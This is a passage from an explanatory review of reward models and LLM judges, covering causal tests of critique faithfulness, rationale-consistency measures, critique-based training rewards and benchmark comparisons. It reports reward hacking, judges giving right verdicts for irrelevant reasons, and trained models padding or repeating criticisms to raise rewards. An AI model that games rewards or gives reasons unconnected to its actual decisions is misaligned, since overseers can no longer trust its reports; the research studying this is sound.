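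He and colleagues also asked a language model which of the two answers better matched each explanation, and it picked the higher-scoring answer 82 to 92 percent of the time. So the explanations usually described a real difference that favored the higher-scoring answer, but changing that difference often failed to move the reward as predicted. An auditor who only checked whether an explanation fitted the two answers would have accepted many that failed the causal test.

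Some failures may have been caused by errors in the rewriting. Two language models rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average for making the intended change and little else, but people did not do a comparable check.

The explanations did help find biases. From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six suspected biases, including a preference for answers that repeat the user's details or quote precise uncertainty ranges. They added the favored features to worse answers and retrained the model to keep preferring the better ones. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks can fool a reward model, rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so the targeted examples account for about 2.5 points of the gain.

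### What each test can establish

The three judges from the start of this section show why one test is rarely enough. All of them chose Answer B. The table gives the answer each would choose after a change to the leaflet pair:

| How the judge works | Swap the order of the answers | Replace the critique with one that favours A | Correct A's dose and cut it to 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the second answer, then justifies it | A | B | B |
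| Leans toward the second answer, then follows its critique | A | A | B |
| Finds the faults, then follows its critique | B | A | A |

Swapping the order of the responses exposes the position bias but can't show whether the critique influenced the verdict. This kind of test also detects only the cues that someone thinks to change, so a judge that passes may still respond to others.

Replacing the critique shows whether the verdict depends on it. The replacement should be something the judge could plausibly have written. Otherwise the verdict may change, or stay the same, only because the text is strange. Yuan and colleagues reduced this risk by reusing reasoning the judge had produced under a nearly identical rubric. A judge that follows its critique can still be biased, if the bias affected what it wrote there.

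Correcting the answer tests the stated reasons, and it also works on scalar reward models. But a reason may be genuine even if the verdict doesn't change. Answer A has two serious faults, and correcting the dose would leave it 60 words too long, so a judge that penalizes both faults would still reject it. Tracking the score or the probability of the verdict helps, since the correction should at least bring A closer to winning.

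## Whether the critique gives sound reasons

A critique can determine the verdict and still give bad reasons, such as that one response has a more cheerful tone. Researchers therefore also check whether the reasons are sound, usually by comparing them with the reasons people gave for the same choice.

### Why a choice between two answers hides bad reasons

A judge with a bad reason still has an even chance of choosing the better of two answers. Suppose a judge finds the decisive fault in 60 of 100 pairs and chooses correctly each time. In the other 40 pairs, it writes about something irrelevant and in effect guesses, which adds about 20 correct verdicts. Its accuracy is then about 80 percent, but a quarter of its correct verdicts (20 of 80) come with irrelevant reasons. If it had to find the best of ten answers, guessing would add only about four correct verdicts to the 60, and that share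 would fall to about 6 percent. An irrelevant reason can also do better than chance. If people preferred the longer answer in most of the pairs, a judge whose reason was "it is longer" would usually choose correctly.

Models are much less likely to get the right answer by luck in mathematics, since a flawed solution rarely ends in the right number. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of task in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They had language models solve maths problems from MATH-500 and judge pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators explain their preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, then checked the maths solutions against reference solutions and the models' critiques against the annotators' explanations.

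In mathematics, every model almost always had valid reasoning when its answer was correct. On the pairs, flawed critiques came with 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44 percent of those from a small version of RM-R1. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

One of the study's examples concerns the causes of the French Revolution. The judge wrote that both answers were factually correct and chose the one with the better structure. A person chose the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

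The measured gap between the two tasks is probably somewhat too large. A critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from the human critique, so a judge could fail the check by finding a real fault that the annotator had not mentioned. Still, the French Revolution critique is clearly wrong regardless of what the annotator wrote, and the coin-toss argument predicts a large gap.

Developers who train models on mathematics often remove multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Developers can't do the same for pairwise reward models, because these models have to choose between two answers.

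### Counting the human reasons that a model recovers

Wang, Liu and colleagues, whose advertisement example appeared in the first section, work on Alibaba's Qwen models. They propose a measure called rationale consistency, which is the share of the human reasons for a choice that a model also gives. They calculate it in four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the human explanation for each HelpSteer3 pair into separate points. It keeps concrete ones and drops vague remarks and repetitions. Only pairs with three to seven points stay in the benchmark.
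2. The model under test lists five reasons in order of importance, then gives its verdict.
3. Another language model scores how well each reason matches each human point, from 0 to 1.
4. The researchers take the set of matches with the highest total score and divide that total by the number of human points.

Each of the model's reasons can match only one human reason, and vice versa. Otherwise, a model could write "Answer A ignores the instructions" and get credit for every broken instruction on the human list. If a person gave four reasons and the model matched two fully and one halfway, its rationale consistency for that pair of answers would be 2.5 / 4, or about 0.63.

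For the advertisements, o3 scored 0.75 on rationale consistency and o3-mini scored 0. One of o3's three matches was that the winning answer never mentioned playing in advance, which is a point against o3's own verdict. Rationale consistency therefore measures whether a model's reasons match people's reasons, not whether they support its choice.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 language models, and the best recovered only about 40 percent of the human points. Across the whole benchmark, rationale consistency showed gaps between models that accuracy alone would not have revealed. On this measure, o3-mini scored almost 50 percent lower than o3 at similar accuracy, and Gemini 3 Flash was also well behind Gemini 3 Pro.

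The rankings seem fairly robust. Replacing the language model that does the matching barely changed the scores. The models ranked in a similar order on a second benchmark of 207 creative writing pairs with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). The absolute values are harder to interpret. A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60 percent of a model's reasons were false, because some may have been true points that the annotators left out, and the limit of five reasons makes it impossible to match every point on the longest lists.

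The study calls right answers for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually describes a more alarming case, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. o3-mini checked the advertisements poorly, but nothing in these results suggests that it was hiding a goal.

### Rewarding recovered reasons in training

Training on verdicts alone leaves out the reasons, so Wang, Liu and colleagues made the reasons part of the reward. They first score the list of reasons by average precision, a measure from search engine research in which matches near the top count more.

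Suppose that people gave four reasons, and that the first and third reasons on the model's list match two of them. At rank 1, one of one reasons matches, for a precision of 1. At rank 3, two of three match, for a precision of 2/3. Average precision adds up these values and divides by the number of human reasons:

(1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

If the same two matches came at ranks 4 and 5, the result would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16, so the scoring favors putting the most important reasons first. The reward is the average precision if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the model in the example would get 0.42 for a correct verdict. A correct verdict with no matching reasons also gets 0.

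Reasons listed after the last match don't lower the formula's score, so a model could add a false claim at the end of its list without being penalized.

To isolate the effect of the reward, the researchers trained the same models with the new reward and with a verdict-only reward, keeping everything else the same. Rationale consistency changed as follows:

| Test pairs | Before training | Verdict-only reward | Reward for verdict and reasons |
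|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |

Verdict-only training made the reasons worse on both sets. The new reward improved them a lot on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but by only about one point on creative writing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention.

Before training, 18 percent of the reasons in the critiques praised one answer without comparing it with the other. For the leaflet pair, such a reason might be "Answer B is clear and well organized", from which an auditor would learn nothing about Answer A's dose. Verdict-only training raised the share to 62 percent, while the new reward nearly eliminated such reasons.

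The verdicts improved along with the reasons. The larger of the two models scored 87.1 percent on RM-Bench, up from 84.9 percent with verdict-only training, and 82.0 percent on JudgeBench, up from 75.7 percent. Both benchmarks test how well a model judges pairs of responses.

The researchers then used each version as a reward model to train another language model. On the creative writing part of Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model trained with the new reward model scored 69 percent, and the one trained with the verdict-only version scored 62 percent. The creative requests often contained word limits and required elements, which a reward model that checks details is more likely to enforce. On the benchmark's other hard prompts, the scores were 21 and 19 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals.

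### Comparing critiques with a reference

Average precision requires a list of human reasons for every training pair, but most preference datasets contain only the choices. Three other methods also use reference reasons, but they differ in where they get them and how heavily they penalize the model for a bad critique.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to write the references. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged several human reviews into one explanation. For datasets without reviews, it was given the answer people preferred and explained why they preferred it. A second language model identified the decisive factors in the reference and checked whether the critique named them. The reward was 1 if the critique named them and the verdict was correct, and 0 otherwise.

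In the study's main example, a user has frozen during a presentation. The judge prefers the better of two replies because it uses a bulleted list, but the reason given in the reference is that the reply is kind. R-Align gives the judge's critique no credit.

Lai and colleagues also measured the share of correct verdicts that were spurious by this test. On HelpSteer3, the share was 12 percent for GPT-5 with reasoning and 59 percent for RRM-32B, a specialized generative reward model. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share, at 6 percent, but this means little because it had written the references and judged the critiques. The shares for other models also depend heavily on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 12 percent in this test, but 26 percent when Wang, Wang and colleagues measured it against the human critiques.

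Verdict-only training was again harmful, though not consistently. It raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but it also raised the model's share of spurious verdicts from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. R-Align brought that share down to 29.2 percent, with an accuracy of 76.3 percent. In an 8-billion-parameter model, verdict-only training left the share almost unchanged, while R-Align reduced it from 45.8 to 34.6 percent.

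These differences seem to matter when a reward model is used to train another model. RRM-32B and the untrained 14-billion-parameter model were about equally accurate, but RRM-32B had far more spurious verdicts. A language model trained with RRM-32B's rewards got worse on the researchers' tests even as its reward kept rising, while one trained with the 14-billion-parameter model's rewards kept improving. Across the reward models tested, the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching critique correlated with the trained model's performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. The comparison covers only a handful of closely related reward models, so the exact values may not hold up, but the gap is large.

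RM-NLHF, a method by Wang, Wang and colleagues, compares the main arguments of the model's critique with those of a human critique and calculates an F1 score, which penalizes both missing and extra arguments. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the F1 score is above 0.5. For pairs without a human critique, a second model, MetaRM, predicts the bonus. The researchers keep updating MetaRM during training because it becomes less accurate as the critiques change. Like DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model, MetaRM outputs a number without an explanation.

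The penalty for extra arguments was necessary. When the reward counted only how many human arguments the critique covered, the model learned to write too many criticisms. Even with F1, it repeated the same criticism during long training runs, so the researchers had to tell the language model that scores the critiques to check for repetition.

Removing the reward for critiques lowered RM-NLHF's accuracy on each of seven test sets. The reported averages are 64.8 percent with the reward and 61.6 percent without it. But the seven scores with the reward average 63.4 percent, so the gain is about two points rather than three.

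The third method, EnGRICH, is an attempt by Li and colleagues to get more out of a limited supply of human critiques. They used 12,000 pairs with critiques to teach one model to write a list of key points for any pair, and another to check a critique against that list. The checker marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the numbers of points in these three groups, the score is:

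Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a critique matches two of four points and misses the other two, it scores 4 / 6 = 0.67. If it misses one of those two and gets the other wrong, it scores 4 / 7 = 0.57. Leaving out the dose in the leaflet would therefore lower a judge's score less than getting it wrong. The score is added to the reward only when the verdict is correct.

EnGRICH also uses the key points when all of the model's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict. Those attempts get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. EnGRICH then shows the model which points one of its critiques missed or misstated and has it revise that critique, without revealing which answer is better. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original critique in training.

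The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Source of the reference reasons | Reward for a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | Human explanations | 0 to 1, depending on the matches |
| R-Align | Gemini 3 Pro, partly from human reviews | 1 if the critique names the decisive factors, otherwise 0 |
| RM-NLHF | Human critiques, with predicted bonuses for other pairs | 1, plus a bonus if F1 is above 0.5 |
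| EnGRICH | Key points from a model trained on human critiques | 1, plus a bonus that rises with Keypoint-F1 |

The first two methods can score a correct verdict with bad reasons as low as a wrong one. The other two always give a correct verdict most of the reward or at least a fixed part of it, so they still reward lucky guesses.

Li and colleagues trained two base models with three of these rewards and with a verdict-only reward. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

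| Training reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Average precision | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Only EnGRICH clearly beat the verdict-only reward. This result is much less favorable to the two earlier methods than their own studies were, but the comparison has some limits. Li and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and they trained the average-precision version on only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while the verdict-only version had 60,000 pairs. The average-precision version nearly matched the verdict-only version with a fifth of the data, which is a respectable result.

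The quality of the key points affects both the critiques and the verdicts. On Gemma3-12B, 17 percent of EnGRICH's correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique, compared with 26 percent without the Keypoint-F1 bonus. When the researchers stopped improving the key-point writer after its initial training, the figure was 23 percent, but average accuracy fell to 66.7 percent, slightly below verdict-only training. Rewarding a model for agreeing with mediocre key points can apparently improve its critiques while making its verdicts less accurate.

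### When the reference reasons are incomplete

All four methods depend on good reference reasons, and people often have several valid reasons for the same choice. If an annotator rejected Answer A for its length and never compared the dose with the leaflet, a judge that noticed the dose was wrong would get no credit for finding the more important fault.

Lai and colleagues accept that strict matching could penalize valid alternatives, but they think this rarely happens. The strongest language models have low rates of spurious correctness, from which they infer that good judges converge on the same reasons when the data is good. This is only partly convincing, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references. The result may show that strong language models notice similar things, not that they notice everything valid. The argument is also stronger for the decisive reason than for a full list of reasons,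 since Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the best models recovered only about 40 percent of the human points.

A more obvious method is to ask a language model whether the critique is sound, without giving it a reference. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried this on 49 critiques they had labelled as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73 percent of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and 92 percent of the time when it compared their main arguments with human ones. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49 and 86 percent. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a model needs more than a simple instruction to assess a critique.

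### Checking a critique without reference reasons

Sun and colleagues provide that help by breaking the question into smaller ones. Their method, DeCert, treats a critique as an argument for its verdict and scores it from 0 to 1 on three criteria.

Soundness here means only that a critique's claims are true and follow from one another, a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this comparison. A language model checks each claim against the answers, and a conclusion can score no higher than the lowest-scoring claim it depends on. For example, if a critique says Answer B is more accurate because it gives a pharmacy's address, but Answer B doesn't give that address, the conclusion fails too.

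**Coverage** measures whether the critique addresses the issues that matter. Another language model lists and weights up to six of them before seeing any critique. If it assigned a weight of 3 to the wrong dose and 2 to the excess length, a critique that correctly identified only the wrong dose would score 3/5, or 0.6.

**Decision support** measures whether the claims are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion has a fixed weight, and A's advantage on it can range from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better). The critique may not settle the exact value, so DeCert works out what range of values its verified claims allow. A criterion that the critique ignores could have any value from −1 to 1. For a verdict in favor of A, the guaranteed margin uses the lowest value in each range:

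Guaranteed margin = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_K L_K

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and L_k is the lowest advantage for A that the critique allows.

Take a new pair and suppose that correctness has a weight of 0.6 and clarity has a weight of 0.4. A critique establishes that A's advantage on correctness is between 0.5 and 1, ignores clarity and chooses A. The guaranteed margin is:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

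The critique does not secure its verdict, because B could still win overall by being much clearer. DeCert converts the margin to a score of (1 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.45. If the critique also showed that the answers were equally clear, the margin would be 0.3 and the verdict would be secure.

This test can be too strict. For coding and science questions, Sun and colleagues give correctness a weight of 0.40. A critique that proved A completely superior on correctness but discussed nothing else would have a guaranteed margin of 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, although most people would prefer a working program to a broken one. The instructions also let the judge skip criteria on which the answers do not differ, but the test then counts the full weight of those criteria against the verdict.

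The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so a critique that gets 0 on any one of them gets 0 overall. One of the study's examples shows why the separate scores are useful. The question is how many hours light takes to travel a certain distance. Answer A correctly calculates 6.62 hours, while Answer B makes a conversion error and arrives at about five minutes. Two critiques choose A. The first identifies the error. The second describes the five-minute figure as factually correct and gives other reasons for choosing A. Both get full marks for decision support, but the second gets only 0.23 for soundness and 0.5 for coverage. Its overall score is 0.49, compared with 0.98 for the first.

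Sun and colleagues tested the score by damaging 2,000 critiques. The score fell noticeably for 90 percent of those with made-up evidence, 92 percent of those with a reversed verdict and 67 percent of those with key issues removed. It also fell for about a fifth of the critiques when they added true but irrelevant details, which should have made no difference.

Omissions are the weak point, because GPT-4o mini, the model that lists the important issues, found only 29 percent of those that human annotators identified in 500 examples. The larger GPT-4o found no more than 30 percent. DeCert doesn't need reference reasons, but its list of issues serves a similar purpose and can be just as incomplete.

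For training, DeCert collects eight critiques of each pair and ranks them, placing every critique with a correct verdict above every critique with a wrong one. When all eight verdicts are correct, verdicts alone give no basis for preferring one critique to another, but DeCert can still train the model to prefer the best critique to the worst if their scores differ enough.

Training Qwen3-8B with DeCert instead of on verdicts alone, using the same data, raised its accuracy from 73.5 to 76.2 percent on RM-Bench and from 48.3 to 52.0 percent on JudgeBench, where the judge had to be right with the answers in both orders. A Llama model improved by similar amounts.

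The critiques also came closer to human reasons, which DeCert never uses in training. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark from Wang, Liu and colleagues, average precision rose from 0.21 before training to 0.26 afterwards. It reached only 0.22 when training left out the comparisons between correct critiques, so most of the gain came from those comparisons. The gain is encouraging because the benchmark is independent of DeCert's scoring rules, but 0.26 still leaves most of the human reasons unmatched.

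### Sound reasons that may not be the real ones

A critique can match human reasons without being faithful. Under any of these rewards, a model could learn to write what an expert would write and, separately, to pick the answer people prefer. It would earn a high reward even if it never used the critique to choose.

When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons and ignored the verdict, the model began giving verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. Multiplying the two rewards discourages such contradictions because both parts have to be right, but it doesn't require the reasons to produce the verdict. The same limit applies to the "fidelity" that Lai and colleagues report, which they define as a correct verdict plus agreement with the reference. Only the causal tests in the previous section can show whether a judge relied on its critique.

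Sun and colleagues tested whether critiques respond to the evidence. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, as if someone had corrected the dose in the leaflet summary. The Llama model updated its assessment of that issue in 65 percent of cases before DeCert training and 89 percent after. The share of critiques that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34 to 11 percent. The trained judges were also less sensitive to the order of the answers, although the training had not specifically targeted this.

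These results suggest that the critiques describe the answers being judged and don't just repeat stock phrases. Sun and colleagues say that the results do not establish how the judge reaches its decision. A judge could describe the corrected dose accurately and still choose the answer with the smoother prose.

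## Accuracy on reward benchmarks

Reward benchmarks measure only whether the verdict is correct, so a correct verdict reached for the wrong reasons counts as much as a well-reasoned one. In published tests, written reasoning clearly improves accuracy on maths, code and logic, and improves it less elsewhere. It can also take hundreds of times longer than a direct verdict.

### What each benchmark measures

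RewardBench (2024) has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They fall into four categories: 358 ordinary chat requests, 456 hard ones where the worse answer looks appealing, 740 about safety, and 1,431 that test reasoning in maths and code. A model earns one point for scoring the better answer higher and half a point for a tie. The overall score weights the four categories equally, so one chat prompt counts about four times as much as one reasoning prompt. Some versions add older datasets at half weight, which is the main reason ArmoRM scores 89.0 in its developers' paper and 90.4 in later tables.

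Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, describe RewardBench as close to saturation, and the best score in their comparison is 95.1. They also point out that in the maths pairs, the better answer often puts its result in a box, while the worse one puts it after "# Answer", so a model could score points by recognizing the format without checking the maths.

RM-Bench covers chat, safety, maths and code, and tests whether a model can detect small errors regardless of style. The better answer has the more attractive style in its easy pairs, while the worse answer does in its hard pairs. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the scalar reward model that scores 95.1 on RewardBench, gets 91.8 percent of the easy pairs right but only 44.8 percent of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The best published averages on RM-Bench are in the mid-80s, so it can still distinguish between models.

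JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers covering knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. In each pair, one answer is objectively correct and the other is not. GPT-4o gets about 57 percent of the pairs right. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, gets only 67.5 percent of the knowledge pairs right but all of the coding pairs, so the coding part of the benchmark is already saturated for such models.

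Most RewardBench 2 questions require picking the best of four answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent instead of 50. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on both versions of RewardBench. INF-ORM falls from 95.1 on the first to 76.5 on the second, and GPT-4o falls from 86.7 to 64.9. The highest RewardBench 2 score listed is 77.2.

### Published scores

The table below gives results from studies published in 2025 and 2026. It includes two branch-and-rethink models (BR-RM), which Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Think Twice*. In their first turn, these models pick a few of nine criteria and sketch possible problems with each answer. In the second, they reread the answers in light of those problems and give a verdict. F/S-RM is Wu and colleagues' own model, shown here in the mode where it writes out its reasoning.

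"Developers" means that a model's own developers ran the test. "Not stated" means that the source lists the score without saying who ran it.

| Model and year | Kind | Size | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Source | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (2024) | Attributes | 8B | 90.4 | – | 67.7 | 59.7 | Wu and colleagues | Not stated |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (2024) | Attributes | 340B | 92.0 | – | 69.5 | – | Jiao and colleagues | Not stated |
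| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024) | Scalar | 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 70.9 | 70.2 | Wu and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Not stated |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | Scalar | 8B | – | 74.5 | – | – | Huang and colleagues | Not stated |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | Scalar | 8B | 93.7 | – | 82.6 | 73.4 | Wu and colleagues | Not stated |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Generative | Undisclosed | 86.7 | 64.9 | 72.5 | 56.6 | Wu and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Not stated |
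| o3-mini, high effort (2025) | Generative | Undisclosed | – | – | – | 80.9 | Wu and colleagues | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Generative | Undisclosed | – | 77.2 | – | – | Huang and colleagues | Not stated |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled (2025) | Generative | 32B | 90.9 | – | 83.9 | – | Jiao and colleagues | Developers |
| BR-RM (2025) | Generative | 8B | 91.0 | – | 85.0 | – | Jiao and colleagues | Developers |
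| BR-RM (2025) | Generative | 14B | 92.1 | – | 85.9 | – | Jiao and colleagues | Developers |
| F/S-RM, writing (2026) | Generative | 8B | 90.9 | – | 85.9 | 72.4 | Wu and colleagues | Developers |

Some of these numbers differ from the published ones because the sources average in different ways. Wu and colleagues report 91.9 on RewardBench and 88.2 on RM-Bench for F/S-RM, weighting every pair equally. The other rows appear to weight categories equally, which would give F/S-RM 90.9 and 85.9. On JudgeBench, Wu and colleagues report 86.2 for o3-mini, averaging the four categories. Weighting every pair equally, as for F/S-RM, gives 80.9.

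Wu and colleagues call F/S-RM state of the art because a version that writes only when uncertain averages 84.3 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. After the correction, which weights categories equally on the first two benchmarks, the average is 83.1, slightly below the 83.2 of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Their comparison also leaves out the Llama-based versions of Skywork-Reward-V2.

Differences of two or three points between rows mean little. The same study reports RM-Bench scores of 67.7 and 69.3 for ArmoRM in different tables, and 70.9 and 73.8 for INF-ORM. The table above omits the study's JudgeBench scores for DeepSeek-GRM-27B and Gemini 1.5 Pro because they exactly match the scores that other studies report for these models on a different benchmark, RMB. The sources also don't cover the strongest general-purpose models of 2026, which might well score higher.

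The two attribute-based models do poorly on RM-Bench, but so does INF-ORM, a scalar model from the same year as ArmoRM and much larger. The attribute-based models' low scores are more likely due to their age than to their use of attributes. Measuring how much explanations contribute to accuracy requires comparing models that differ in little else.

### The same model with and without explanations

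ArmoRM's developers built it on an existing scalar reward model and left that model's internal representation unchanged, which allows an early comparison between the two. On RewardBench, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* reports 89.0 for ArmoRM and 83.6 for the scalar model. ArmoRM scored about 12 points higher on hard chat and 11 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on ordinary chat. The overall gain must come from the new output layers and the data used to train them. This does not show that named attributes were necessary, because ArmoRM's heads and gate were trained on ratings and preferences from many datasets. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found slightly higher accuracy with one attribute than with five. The contribution-based models described earlier also lost some accuracy in exchange for interpretability.

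For critiques, *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* trained scalar reward models on the same 5,000 preference pairs, with and without critiques in the input. The average over RewardBench's four categories depended on both the starting model and the critic:

| Starting model | No critiques | Critiques by Command R | Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-35B-Base | 56.5 | 59.2 | 68.0 |
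| Command R | 69.5 | 65.8 | 70.4 |

Command R is a further-trained version of Command-35B-Base. Its average score fell by almost four points when it was given its own critiques. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the average by only one point, improving results on hard chat but lowering them elsewhere. The big improvement came when a base model was given critiques from a much stronger model, so a large part of that gain probably reflects GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge. Oddly, nearly all these reward models did far worse than chance on ordinary chat, the easiest category for most models.

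Wu and colleagues' F/S-RM provides a closer comparison. It is a single model, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, that judges in two modes. In fast mode, it reads both answers and outputs "A" or "B" as its first token. In slow mode, the researchers add the word "tie" to the end of the prompt so that the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They first trained the model to give fast verdicts on 20,000 pairs, then used reinforcement learning to improve the slow ones.

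The benefit of writing for the 8-billion-parameter version depended heavily on the subject:

| Test pairs | Fast | Slow | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, maths | 75.7 | 89.4 | +13.7 |
| RM-Bench, code | 64.9 | 75.8 | +10.9 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 93.1 | 94.5 | +1.4 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 82.7 | 83.9 | +1.2 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 58.6 | 77.6 | +19.0 |
| JudgeBench, coding | 67.9 | 81.0 | +13.1 |
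| JudgeBench, maths | 78.4 | 82.1 | +3.7 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 62.6 | 61.9 | −0.7 |

This pattern makes sense because writing lets a model work through a calculation or trace a program one step at a time, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. The smaller, 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy on knowledge fell from 63.6 to 58.0 percent when it wrote.

The comparison still favours the slow mode somewhat, because the second stage of training aimed at slow verdicts. Wu and colleagues also report results for 8-billion-parameter models trained in only one stage. A model trained only for fast verdicts scored 87.8 on RewardBench, 80.1 on RM-Bench and 64.4 on JudgeBench. A model trained only by reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict scored 87.6, 83.4 and 70.7. Writing out the reasoning made almost no difference on RewardBench, but added about three points on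 RM-Bench and six on JudgeBench.

A reward model does not seem to need to write anything to resist attractive style. Wu and colleagues present accuracy on hard RM-Bench pairs as a strength of generative reward models, but their fast mode gets 81.5 percent of these pairs right, slightly more than its 79.4 percent on easy pairs. The fast mode may benefit from processing both answers together, whereas a scalar reward model like INF-ORM scores each answer separately.

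### Data and base models

More training data can help as much as writing does. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and F/S-RM start from the same base model, but Wu and colleagues put Skywork's training data at 20 million annotations, a thousand times as many as F/S-RM's. With equal category weights for RewardBench and RM-Bench, the scores are:

| Model built on Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
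|---|---|---|---|
| F/S-RM, fast | 86.9 | 79.1 | 65.1 |
| F/S-RM, slow | 90.9 | 85.9 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |

Skywork generates no text, yet it beats the slow mode on two of the three benchmarks. Skywork and the fast mode also differ in design, so the gap between them may not be due entirely to data. But a developer with enough good preference data can apparently get most of the accuracy without the critiques.

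The base model also affects accuracy. RM-R1 writes critiques at every size, but its RM-Bench score rises from 70.2 with 7 billion parameters to 79.1 with 32 billion. Starting from a different 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 raises its maths accuracy from 67.0 to 83.9 percent but lowers its safety accuracy from 92.6 to 85.3 percent. Comparing an old scalar model with a new generative one mixes all these effects together.

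Longer reasoning does not always improve accuracy. Jiao and colleagues trained versions of their 14-billion-parameter model with one to four turns of reasoning. Accuracy peaked at two turns on all three of their benchmarks and then declined. They suspect that the model began reporting errors that weren't there as it repeatedly checked the answers.

Huang and colleagues found a similar split between subjects on answers that average about 3,000 tokens. Scalar reward models did well overall, while Gemini 2.5 Flash led on maths with 90.2 percent. Huang and colleagues credit written reasoning for this lead, which is plausible. But GPT-4.1 got only 78.4 percent on the same questions, slightly less than the 78.7 percent of a scalar Skywork model with 3 billion parameters.

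Their results also show how much a generative reward model can depend on the task format. Three generative models trained as judges often failed to give a valid verdict when they had to choose among four answers or score them one by one, whereas a scalar reward model always returns a number. The 32-billion-parameter RISE-Judge gave invalid output 23 percent of the time when choosing and 47 percent when scoring.

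### Why two studies disagree about written reasoning

Two studies from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether judges should reason in writing. In their study of score probabilities, Wang and colleagues tested four language models with and without a brief explanation before the score. When they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, the models did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning and found that the reasoning usually helped a lot.

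The 40 comparisons cover only judges that give scores. Wang and colleagues also asked judges to choose between two answers, which is what Jayarao and colleagues did. The RewardBench results below separate the two tasks:

| Study | Judge | Task | No written reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Score each answer alone | 88.0 | 87.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Score each answer alone | 79.3 | 72.7 |
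| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Choose between two | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Choose between two | 68.6 | 74.2 |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Choose between two | 79.1 | 89.7 |

The studies agree that writing an explanation helps small models choose between two answers. They disagree about scoring because, as described earlier, a judge's probabilities contain less information once it has written an explanation. This loss matters only if developers use those probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested judges that scored one answer at a time. Dropping the explanation raised RewardBench accuracy by 6.5 points on average when they used the averaged score, but by only 1.4 when they used the single most likely score.

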